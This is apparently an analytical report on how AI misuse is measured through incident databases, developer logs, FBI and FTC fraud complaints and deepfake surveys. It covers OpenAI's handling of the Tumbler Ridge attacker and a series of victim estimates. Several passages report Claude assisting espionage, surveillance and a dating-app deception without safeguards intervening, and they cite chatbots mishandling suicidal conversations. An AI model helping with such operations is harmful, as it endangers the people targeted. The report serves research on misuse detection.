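Suppose a database has 100 deepfakes. Forty are public videos that the press reports after one day, and 60 are private scams that it reports after 100 days, so the true median delay is 100 days. Now suppose editors record the date of the first article as the incident date for 20 of the scams. Those 20 delays become zero, which means 60 of the 100 delays are now one day or less, and the median falls to one day. The mean falls only from about 60 days to about 40.

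Abraham and colleagues measured delays from the incident date in the AI Incident Database, which may be later than the date the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues compared databases' dates with the start dates in the records and found that the harm had typically begun 117 days earlier. If the same were true of deepfakes in the AI Incident Database, most of the delay would have passed before the date from which Abraham and colleagues measured.

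However, the 117-day figure covers all kinds of harm, and most of the merged incidents come from the OECD monitor, where the date presumably depends on when the news appeared. The gap in the AI Incident Database could be much smaller. Paeth and colleagues do confirm that its editors often struggle to tell when a harm began, particularly with long-running campaigns.

Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years and negative delays, in which an article seems to predate the incident it describes. Together these made up roughly 8–13% of the records. The negative delays are direct evidence that some dates are wrong, and the five-year limit removes the harms that took longest to come to light. The investment fraud that reportedly began around 2020 and entered the database in autumn 2025 would be close to that limit.

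The one-day median is therefore probably accurate for public fakes and too short for private fraud. The data do not show how much of it comes from the way editors enter dates. Researchers could check by taking a random sample of deepfake entries, finding the earliest sign of harm in the articles, and recalculating the delays. Until then, the figure measures only how soon the press reports on a deepfake after its listed date, so it does not show that a victim or developer usually learns of one within a day.

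### What the databases are good for

Incident databases can show that a kind of misuse exists. One well-documented case of a fraudster using a live video deepfake proves that the technique works, even if nobody knows how many other cases there were. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases to set a minimum, because the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number of genuine, separate cases on record.

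The articles also contain details that a count leaves out. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from the two hand-edited databases and found that most resulted from how people used the systems rather than from technical faults, and that most harmed somebody other than the user. The proportions depend on what the press chose to cover. But the finding matters for developers because a complaint form inside a chatbot or voice app reaches only its users, and not people like Ingrid, who had never opened the app that cloned her grandson's voice.

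Readers who know an industry well may be able to get more out of the articles than a statistical model can. Abraham and colleagues tried this with the self-driving incidents, excluding Teslas and cases outside California. From the remaining articles they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the first crash of Cruise's Californian expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say that two of these correspond to important changes in the mandatory reports, but the closest changes in their statistical analysis were in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is loose. The researchers had also already analysed the mandatory reports, so the test was not blind. Even so, they learned from the articles which company was expanding or leaving, which they could not have learned from the monthly counts.

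The databases are also useful for studying the press and the public. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's articles into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how much of the coverage each theme receives. A count of news articles is the right measure of coverage. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study how people respond to harm, and found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, led to the strongest demands for new laws. When large technology companies had both built and deployed the system, many incidents drew little or no formal response.

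For a developer, the most useful part of an entry is often the description of the method. An article about an investment scam may quote the fraudsters' script or name the app that produced their videos. The developer can then search its logs for similar text or for accounts connected to that app, and may find other victims the press hasn't covered. This works only if the developer hosts the model and still has the logs when the article appears.

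## What developers find in their own logs

A developer that runs its own model can find misuse that no victim or newspaper has reported, sometimes before anyone has been harmed. Every request goes to the developer's servers, where staff can search the stored requests and connect them to an account.

### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users of ChatGPT. Software first scans what people write and how they behave, using lists of known harmful material and AI models that look for signs of a violation. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or close the account. Human review is needed because a novelist and a would-be attacker may ask much the same questions about guns.

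Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has four ways of finding misuse, according to its *Threat Intelligence*: detection software, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, contains examples of most of these. In May 2026 the software blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research, which led staff to investigate the platform behind it. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led staff to an account writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to fake grassroots tweets in Kenya. In most of the other cases where Anthropic explains how it found the misuse, its own staff or software detected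 it first.

If the fraudster who called Ingrid used a hosted voice service, its logs may contain the grandson's holiday audio and the words the fraudster wanted the voice to speak. Software could flag a script in which somebody begs a grandparent for money, and staff could close the account the same day, but they wouldn't know who Ingrid was or whether she had paid.

Anthropic's investigators can often see a propaganda campaign while people are still preparing it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. But the investigators can't follow the material once it leaves Claude, and must then rely on public research and other companies' data.

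A developer can therefore find misuse before the harm starts, which makes its detection lag negative. Anthropic closed one account whose user was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The user was still piloting the system, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real targets.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account came too late to stop the surveillance, because the system runs on local computers with other AI models.

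### When the misuse began and who noticed

Developers' accounts rarely give both dates needed to calculate a detection lag. The table below shows eight cases, and a dash means the row's source does not give the information. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates Anthropic's long report to 10 September 2026. For several bans, the only available date is the period the report covers.

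| Case | Activity began | Developer noticed | Ban | Made public | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude | — | — | By November 2025 | November 2025 | — |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Mid-2025 | 11 September 2025, or later | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Propaganda for a Central African radio station | — | — | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | All Eyes on Wagner |
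| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | — | — | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Grant application for virus research | — | May 2026 | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | — | May to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | — | — | June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | — |
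| ChatGPT account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker | — | June 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 | OpenAI |

In the espionage case, a state-sponsored group got Claude to try to break into targets around the world with little human help. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the group's methods but not when the attacks began or when the company noticed them.

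The fake news sites are the only case with an entry in every column, but some of the dates are uncertain. A French advertising agency registered the web addresses in mid-2025, and most of the fake accounts that promoted the sites date from June and July. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs" of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. That may be the day staff noticed the network, or only the day the articles appeared, which staff could have found much later. If staff noticed the network that day, at least 11 weeks, and possibly almost a year, passed before the ban.

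Anthropic says it stopped this network early, meaning before it had a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A lag of several months may do little damage when hardly anyone reads the propaganda, but it would be much more harmful with hacking, since some attackers in Anthropic's report needed only two or three hours to break in and steal data. A lone activist who targeted European political parties and media in spring 2026 continued for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

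None of the eight cases is known to have started with a discovery by an outside security firm. A Russian espionage operation in the same report comes closest. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft's threat researchers described how the operation stole data from hotel guests, but the order of publication does not show who noticed it first. Security firms also tend to investigate from the victim's side, where they may find the malware without being able to tell which AI model helped write it.

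OpenAI also publishes threat reports. Its February 2026 report covers romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

### Why published cases give no detection rate

Suppose one developer finds 20 of the 25 fraud rings that use its model, and another finds 20 of 2,000. The first has caught 80% of the rings and the second 1%, but both can publish a report with 20 cases, because neither report would include the rings its developer missed.

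Companies also choose which detected cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Most of them involve spies, propagandists or weapons engineers. Ordinary fraudsters may be far more numerous among people who misuse Claude, but their methods are less interesting to write about.

Some misuse gets past the safeguards for a while. In one of three linked Chinese surveillance operations, Claude did what the user asked over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic eventually found the operation, but the case doesn't show how many similar ones it has yet to find.

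A developer could estimate its detection rate by having staff read a random sample of conversations, flagged or not. If they found 50 attempts at fraud and the software had flagged 30 of those, the rate would be about 60%. The sample would have to be very large, because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an attempt, staff would need to read half a million to find 50. They would also miss any fraud that looks innocent, so the true rate would be lower than 60%.

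Anthropic came closer to active surveillance when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. Unlike a collection of notable cases, the search had a defined population and period, but it covered only activity that the company could already link to such institutions.

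Comparing two developers' lists of offenders would give too low an estimate of the total, because developers exchange tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over Kenya. Some offenders use models from several companies, and a capture–recapture estimate infers the total from the overlap between the lists. The method assumes that each company found its offenders independently. Each tip adds to the overlap and so lowers the estimate.

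### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's review of cyber threats covers many more cases, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company included only the banned accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the attackers had used. An account used for weeks leaves more detail than one closed after three messages, so the sample probably overrepresents long-running cases.

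In the sample of 832 accounts, 560 users (67%) had Claude help them prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The shares among all attackers who use Claude could be quite different.

The review also finds that attackers became more dangerous. Its scoring system rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. This may be a real change, and Anthropic has other evidence that attackers are handing more of their work to AI, but a change in which cases staff documented could produce the same figures. Suppose 33% of banned attackers were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and staff were at first equally likely to document these cases and lower-risk ones in detail. If staff later became 2.6 times as likely to document a case rated medium or higher as a lower-risk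 one, the share in the sample would still rise from 33% to 56%.

The number of attackers behind the 832 accounts could also be lower or higher than 832. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a single account that Anthropic found in another investigation served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### Counting harms that nobody reported

Unlike complaints, logs can reveal misuse even when victims don't recognise the harm or tell anyone. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play fictional singles on more than 20 dating apps, although it advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Most of those people presumably thought they were talking to a human, so a survey of victims would have missed them.

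The figure of 25,000 counts everyone exposed to the deception, but the logs don't show how many of them paid for extra messages or how much they lost. Single conversations contained little evidence of the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Staff had to look at the operation as a whole to recognise it.

One figure from a developer's own data can also support an estimate for a whole country. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of badly handled conversations in the United States on that percentage. Their work concerns harm to the users themselves rather than misuse, but the method could apply to misuse too.

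They started from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% of them were American. To include other companies' chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. They then applied the 0.15% and OpenAI's test results on how often its models respond badly. The table shows these steps for one week at the start of the period and one at the end.

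| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbot users per week | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of bad responses | 60% | 8% |
| Badly handled conversations per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The number of users rose sevenfold, but the weekly number of badly handled conversations was about the same at the end as at the start. The yearly total still rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, because use grew quickly until July 2025 while the share of bad responses was still about 60%.

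The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published once, held for all of 2024 and 2025.
- Americans are as likely as other users to have such conversations.
- People who use other chatbots behave like people who use ChatGPT, and those chatbots respond as well or as badly.
- Each person has one such conversation a week.
- The test results apply to ordinary conversations, although OpenAI measured them on "challenging" ones.

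The last assumption probably makes the estimate too high, since a model is likely to do better in easier conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also had to simplify the test results, because OpenAI published some of them only as graphs or relative changes.

The 0.15% is hard to measure, as OpenAI acknowledges, because small errors matter a lot when something is rare. If software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who had shown no such signs, about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. If the true share in 2024 was 0.05%, the estimate for that year would fall in proportion, from 2.4 million to 0.8 million.

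Even that lower figure is far larger than the four individual American cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD monitor for the two years. Dividing four by several million does not give a reporting fraction, because the news covers deaths, injuries and lawsuits, and most bad responses probably lead to none of these. A news database therefore can't measure how often chatbots respond badly, but a developer can make a rough estimate.

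Developers could publish the same kind of percentage for suspected fraud, and researchers could scale it up in the same way. The percentage would probably be less accurate, because people in distress often say so, while fraudsters have good reason to hide what a message is for.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, at least seven months before the shooting, and had not told the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported this on 21 February.

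In a letter to Canada's AI minister five days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had reviewed the account. Software detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Staff had debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026).

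The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after news of the shooting made the attacker's name public. It then gave the details to the police. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that the attacker used "various accounts" after the ban.

The first account would count as a success in a measure of what reaches developers, because OpenAI knew about the danger months before anyone was hurt, but as a failure in a measure of what reaches the police. Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but without one the police could not act on what OpenAI knew.

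#### Why companies do not refer every case

A company that tells the police about every violent conversation will mostly report people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff ban 10,000 users a year over such conversations and that ten of them later attack somebody. If the company refers them all, the police receive 1,000 reports for every attacker. If it refers only users who mention a target, a weapon and a date, it might send 100 reports that include two of the ten attackers. The police would have far fewer reports to check, but they would not be told about the other eight attackers.

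O'Leary gives privacy as the other reason for restraint. People talk to chatbots about violent thoughts, films and news, and many would object to a company passing these conversations to the police. Deciding whether to report a violent conversation also usually requires a guess about what the user will do next. The decision is easier for some other content, such as child exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

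#### What changed

OpenAI has since relaxed its threshold. Its staff can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. OpenAI still informs the police only if the risk is imminent and credible, according to its April 2026 description of the rules.

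It is unclear when the threshold changed. According to the letter, the work with experts took place "several months" before the end of February, which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date, a day after the company had failed to answer similar questions. The date matters because new rules help with old cases only if somebody reviews them again. If OpenAI relaxed the threshold in autumn 2025, reviewing the accounts it had already banned could have brought this one to police attention before February.

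The minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a review in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police. The result would show how many referrals the old threshold had prevented, which would be useful well beyond this case. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

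Seven families are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging that the company kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). In July the government of British Columbia was also planning legal action over the failure to notify the police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in June 2025.

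## Fraud victims' complaints to the authorities

Fraud victims know what they lost, which a developer's logs rarely show even when they show somebody preparing the fraud. But victims rarely know what software the fraudster used. In the United States, they can report online fraud to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI set up in 2000 and which now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day.

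### From a fake trading site to the FBI

In an invented case, Walter, a dentist in Ohio, is on social media on 1 February 2025 when he sees a fraudster's AI-generated video, in which a famous investor appears to recommend a trading club. Walter joins the club's group chat, where a chatbot writes most of the messages, and on 10 February he sends $5,000 in cryptocurrency to a trading website. The site shows him large profits, so he sends another $134,000 over the next five months. When he tries to withdraw money on 20 July, the site demands $6,000 in taxes. He pays, and it demands more. On 15 August his daughter convinces him that the site is fake, and on 20 August he files a complaint with IC3.

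The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a common pattern in cryptocurrency investment fraud. Fraudsters approach people through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps and show them invented profits. When victims try to withdraw their money, the fraudsters charge them made-up taxes and fees.

The FBI learned of the fraud against Walter 191 days after his first payment, but he complained within five days of realising that he had been cheated. An easier complaint form could have shortened the delay by five days at most.

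Real victims can also take a long time to notice. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents use complaint data to find and warn people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. The share among all victims is probably lower, because people who have already noticed the fraud need a warning less. The FBI does not report how long victims usually take to complain after their first payment.

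A late complaint can cost the victim money. If IC3 learns of a transfer quickly, it can ask the banks to freeze it. It did so in 3,900 cases of all kinds in 2025, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. By August, it would have been too late to freeze most of Walter's payments.

The public learns about complaints later than the FBI does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* dates the bureau's annual report to 6 April 2026, 420 days after Walter's first payment. His case would appear there only as one of the 72,984 complaints in the investment fraud total.

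### What the AI figures for 2025 count

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints that refer to AI. There were 22,364 (2.2%), with losses of $893 million (4.3%).

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $3 million |
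| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |
| All types, including others | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses and averages about $145,000 per complaint. Ingrid's $6,000 would be counted under romance and family-emergency fraud, but only if she told IC3 that she suspected a cloned voice.

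IC3 classes a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, whether or not an investigator has confirmed that the fraudster used any. In some of these cases, the fraudster may have used AI only as a selling point. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, describes cases against companies that exaggerated how much money customers could make with their AI products. Someone who paid for an AI trading robot that didn't exist would mention AI in a complaint even if the fraudster had used none.

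The FBI's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Each complaint has only one crime type, but the AI-related complaints listed by crime type come to 13,496, about 8,900 fewer than the total. For complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, one table gives 7,623 and another gives 8,712. The 8,900 complaints missing from the list probably include few large investment frauds, because they account for only $95 million in losses, the equivalent of about 650 frauds at $145,000 each.

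### How many victims complain, and to whom

Estimating the number of victims from the number of complaints requires knowing what share of victims complain. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017, which covered frauds such as bills for things people never agreed to buy, useless weight-loss products and false promises of debt relief.

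| Who heard from the victim | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Card company, bank or other payment service | About 12% |
| Better Business Bureau | Just over 2% |
| Local police or consumer agency | 1.5% |
| State authority or federal agency | Less than 1% |
| Any government body or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |

Better Business Bureaus are private organisations that take complaints about companies. The 4.8% is the share of victims who complained to these bureaus or to any level of government, so it does not show what share complain to the FBI. Payment services received complaints from at least four times as many victims as the government did. Many others complained to the seller, which for Walter would mean contacting the people who defrauded him.

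The overall complaint rate barely changed between the three surveys, but it varied widely by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who had bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Reporting rates for drug side effects also vary widely by type of reaction.

The victims in these surveys also lost much less than Walter did. The median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, and three-quarters of the victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less (FTC, 2025). Someone who loses $145,000 has far more reason to contact the authorities, but may also be more ashamed.

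### From 4,356 complaints to an estimate of victims

If 4.8% of victims complain, the 4,356 AI-related complaints about investment fraud represent

4,356 / 0.048 = 90,750 victims,

or about 91,000. This assumes that IC3 receives every complaint that such victims make to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, that each complaint comes from a different victim, and that every victim recognises the AI and mentions it.

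The first assumption probably makes the estimate too low. Less than 1% of the victims in Anderson's surveys complained to a state or federal agency. If 1% of victims complained, the estimate would rise to 436,000.

Allowing for the size of the losses lowers the estimated number of victims. The FTC cites a study that searched the agency's complaint database, which also holds complaints made to other bodies, for the names of consumers affected in nine FTC cases. The reporting rate was 2.0% in cases with an average loss below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. At 6.7%, the 4,356 complaints would represent about 65,000 victims.

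This method is more reliable than asking people whether they remember complaining. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so even 6.7% may be too low for losses like Walter's.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a higher reporting rate of 14%, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which would imply 31,000 victims. If half of victims with very large losses complained, there would be only about 8,700.

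### Whether victims recognise AI

The FBI points out that AI-related losses from investment fraud are far smaller than the total of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap does not prove this, because the number of AI-related complaints would be the same if fraudsters used AI in only 6% of the reported schemes and every victim noticed.

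The FBI's conclusion is still plausible, because much of the AI in these schemes is hard for a victim to see. Fraudsters use it to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, but each victim sees only their own. Fake videos sometimes have noticeable flaws. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the words, or a cough was audible but not visible. A well-written message has no such flaws, which may be one reason only 0.5% of complaints about business email fraud mention AI.

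People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for people under 18. This may be because older people are less likely to recognise AI, but the two groups also report different crimes. Extortion, for example, made up 39% of complaints from the younger group and 5% of those from the older group.

Experiments that ask people to tell real voices from cloned ones can't directly measure the missing share. Participants know that some voices are fake and can listen for flaws, while Ingrid thought her grandson was in trouble. Victims also have time to reconsider afterwards, and some may suspect AI only because they have read about it in the news.

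The complaints do put a lower limit on the share of victims who recognize AI. Of all investment fraud complaints to IC3, 6% are AI-related. If only 6% of the victims of AI-assisted schemes mentioned AI, every reported investment fraud would have involved it, so the share who mention it must be at least 6%, provided that few people mention AI by mistake. If 10% of these victims mention AI, it played a part in 60% of the reported frauds, and if 50% do, it played a part in 12%.

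To allow for recognition, the analyst divides by it as well:

victims = AI-related complaints / (reporting fraction × share of complainants who mention the AI).

| Reporting fraction | Everyone mentions AI | Half mention it | One in ten mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (limit for state and federal agencies) | 436,000 | 871,000 | 4.4 million |
| 4.8% (Anderson) | 91,000 | 182,000 | 908,000 |
| 6.7% (losses above $1,000) | 65,000 | 130,000 | 650,000 |
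| 14% (Consumer Federation of America) | 31,000 | 62,000 | 311,000 |
| 50% (hypothetical, for very large losses) | 9,000 | 17,000 | 87,000 |

The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest. It is implausible, because 4.4 million victims with an average loss of $145,000 would have lost about $632 billion, more than three times the FTC's highest estimate for all consumer fraud in 2024 ($195.9 billion). The other estimates are harder to rule out. If a third of the complainants had mentioned AI only because a fraudster advertised it, every number in the table would fall by a third.

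The complaints are therefore consistent with anything from about 9,000 victims to several hundred thousand, which makes 91,000 an unreliable count. Much of that range comes from not knowing how many people recognise AI.

Police could measure how often victims recognize AI by starting with the fraudsters. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI broke up a fraud network based in Noida, near Delhi, that had cheated more than 600 Americans. Complaints to IC3 had linked the network to $48.7 million in losses. The FBI does not mention AI in this case. But if investigators found voice-cloning software in a similar raid, they could check how many of the victims' complaints had mentioned a cloned voice.

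### Why estimates of the money lost differ so much

Estimates of losses depend even more on how often people report large frauds. In the FTC's data for 2024, only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they accounted for 93% of the reported losses.

To reach $195.9 billion, the FTC assumed that its database contained 2.0% of the losses of people who had lost less than $1,000 and 6.7% of all other losses. It then repeated the calculation on the assumption that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained:

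| Size of loss | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.8 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

Changing that one assumption makes the total more than six times as large. The low estimate is certainly too low, since some people with large losses tell nobody. But the high estimate applies a rate from much smaller frauds to nearly all of the money.

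The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from all AI-related fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. This is roughly IC3's $893 million divided by 14%. Dividing by Anderson's 4.8% instead would give $18.6 billion. The federation writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but IC3's total already includes AI-related complaints, so the $6.3 billion should be part of the $148 billion.

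Complaint totals can also rise because complaining gets easier. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that improving its reporting website substantially increased the number of reports. Complaints to IC3 about investment fraud rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, but the FBI's figures do not show how much of this came from more fraud. There are no figures from an earlier year to compare for AI-related fraud.

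### Whether complaints reach AI developers

IC3 shares complaints with FBI field offices and other law enforcement agencies, and publishes warnings for the public and industry. The FTC runs a larger database, Consumer Sentinel, which more than 2,000 American law enforcers can search. It contains reports from nearly 180 sources, including IC3.

According to the FTC's testimony, Microsoft, MoneyGram and Western Union sent 60,000 reports to the database in 2025, and Apple, LinkedIn and Zelle link to the FTC's complaint website. Neither the FTC nor the FBI describes any routine for passing complaints to AI developers, whereas the British drug regulator forwards reports of side effects to the company that holds the drug's licence. Police can contact a developer during an investigation, but first they need some evidence of which company's model the fraudster used.

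A victim who knew which model was used could name it in a complaint. Consumer Sentinel lets investigators search complaints by the name, address or telephone number of the person or business complained about. For Walter, that would be the fake trading site. He doesn't know which chatbot wrote the messages, and the FBI doesn't break down its published figures on AI by product.

Consumer groups can sometimes name a company when individual victims can't. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America urged the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify over its voice-cloning practices. Such a request alerts the authorities to a company but does not tell the company which of its customers are fraudsters.

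Walter's complaint could be useful to a developer even if it doesn't name a model. He has the address of the trading site and copies of the chat messages. If the FBI sent these to several developers, each could search its logs for them. To find the first messages sent to Walter, though, a developer would need logs that went back more than six months.

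## Reports of sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse imagery

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent. Victims may have better evidence than fraud victims, because the image is often at a web address that anyone can copy. But they usually send that address to the website hosting the image, which can take it down, rather than to the developer of the program that made it.

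Some victims have no website to complain to. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudify" app to turn photographs of clothed female classmates into fake nudes, which they shared in messaging groups. Jiao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) that the girls had never used the app, so a safeguard aimed at its users could not have protected them.

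### What surveys find

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. As in fraud surveys, victims who do not know about the harm answer no, and a few respondents may have answered yes on suspicion alone.

Surveys of intimate-image abuse in general give much higher figures. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which more than one in five adults had experienced such abuse, but that figure includes real photographs, secret recordings and threats to publish.

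Deepfakes may be more common among teenagers. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Among the teenagers, 6% said they had been victims, and 10% said they personally knew one.

Only 34% of these victims had told a parent, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, whereas 62% of the young people who had not been victims said they would if it happened to them. If 6% of the whole sample were victims, the 34% comes from only about 72 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%, which is still well below 62%. People may overestimate how readily they would speak up, or victims may more often come from families where it is hard to talk about such things.

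Thorn surveyed another 1,003 American minors, aged 9 to 17, in November 2025. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) finds that preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone about a sexual experience online or to get help in person, often because they feared shame and judgement. The survey may still overstate how open young people are. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) says that Thorn recruited all participants through their parents or caregivers, and that minors from restrictive homes may be less likely to take part.

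Of the minors who had used a chatbot, 31% had asked it for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. A chatbot's developer might therefore have a victim's account of a deepfake in its logs, although another company's app probably made the image.

### What reaches the hotlines

In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the helpline Childline. Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). In 397 of them (21%), the child believed at least some of the images were fake.

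In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) takes reports through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, twice as many as the year before. These cover every kind of child sexual exploitation, not just deepfakes.

A rough calculation compares these reports with Thorn's 6%.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
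|---|---|---|
| People aged 13 to 17 | About 21 million | About 4 million |
| Victims, if 6% of them | 1.26 million | 240,000 |
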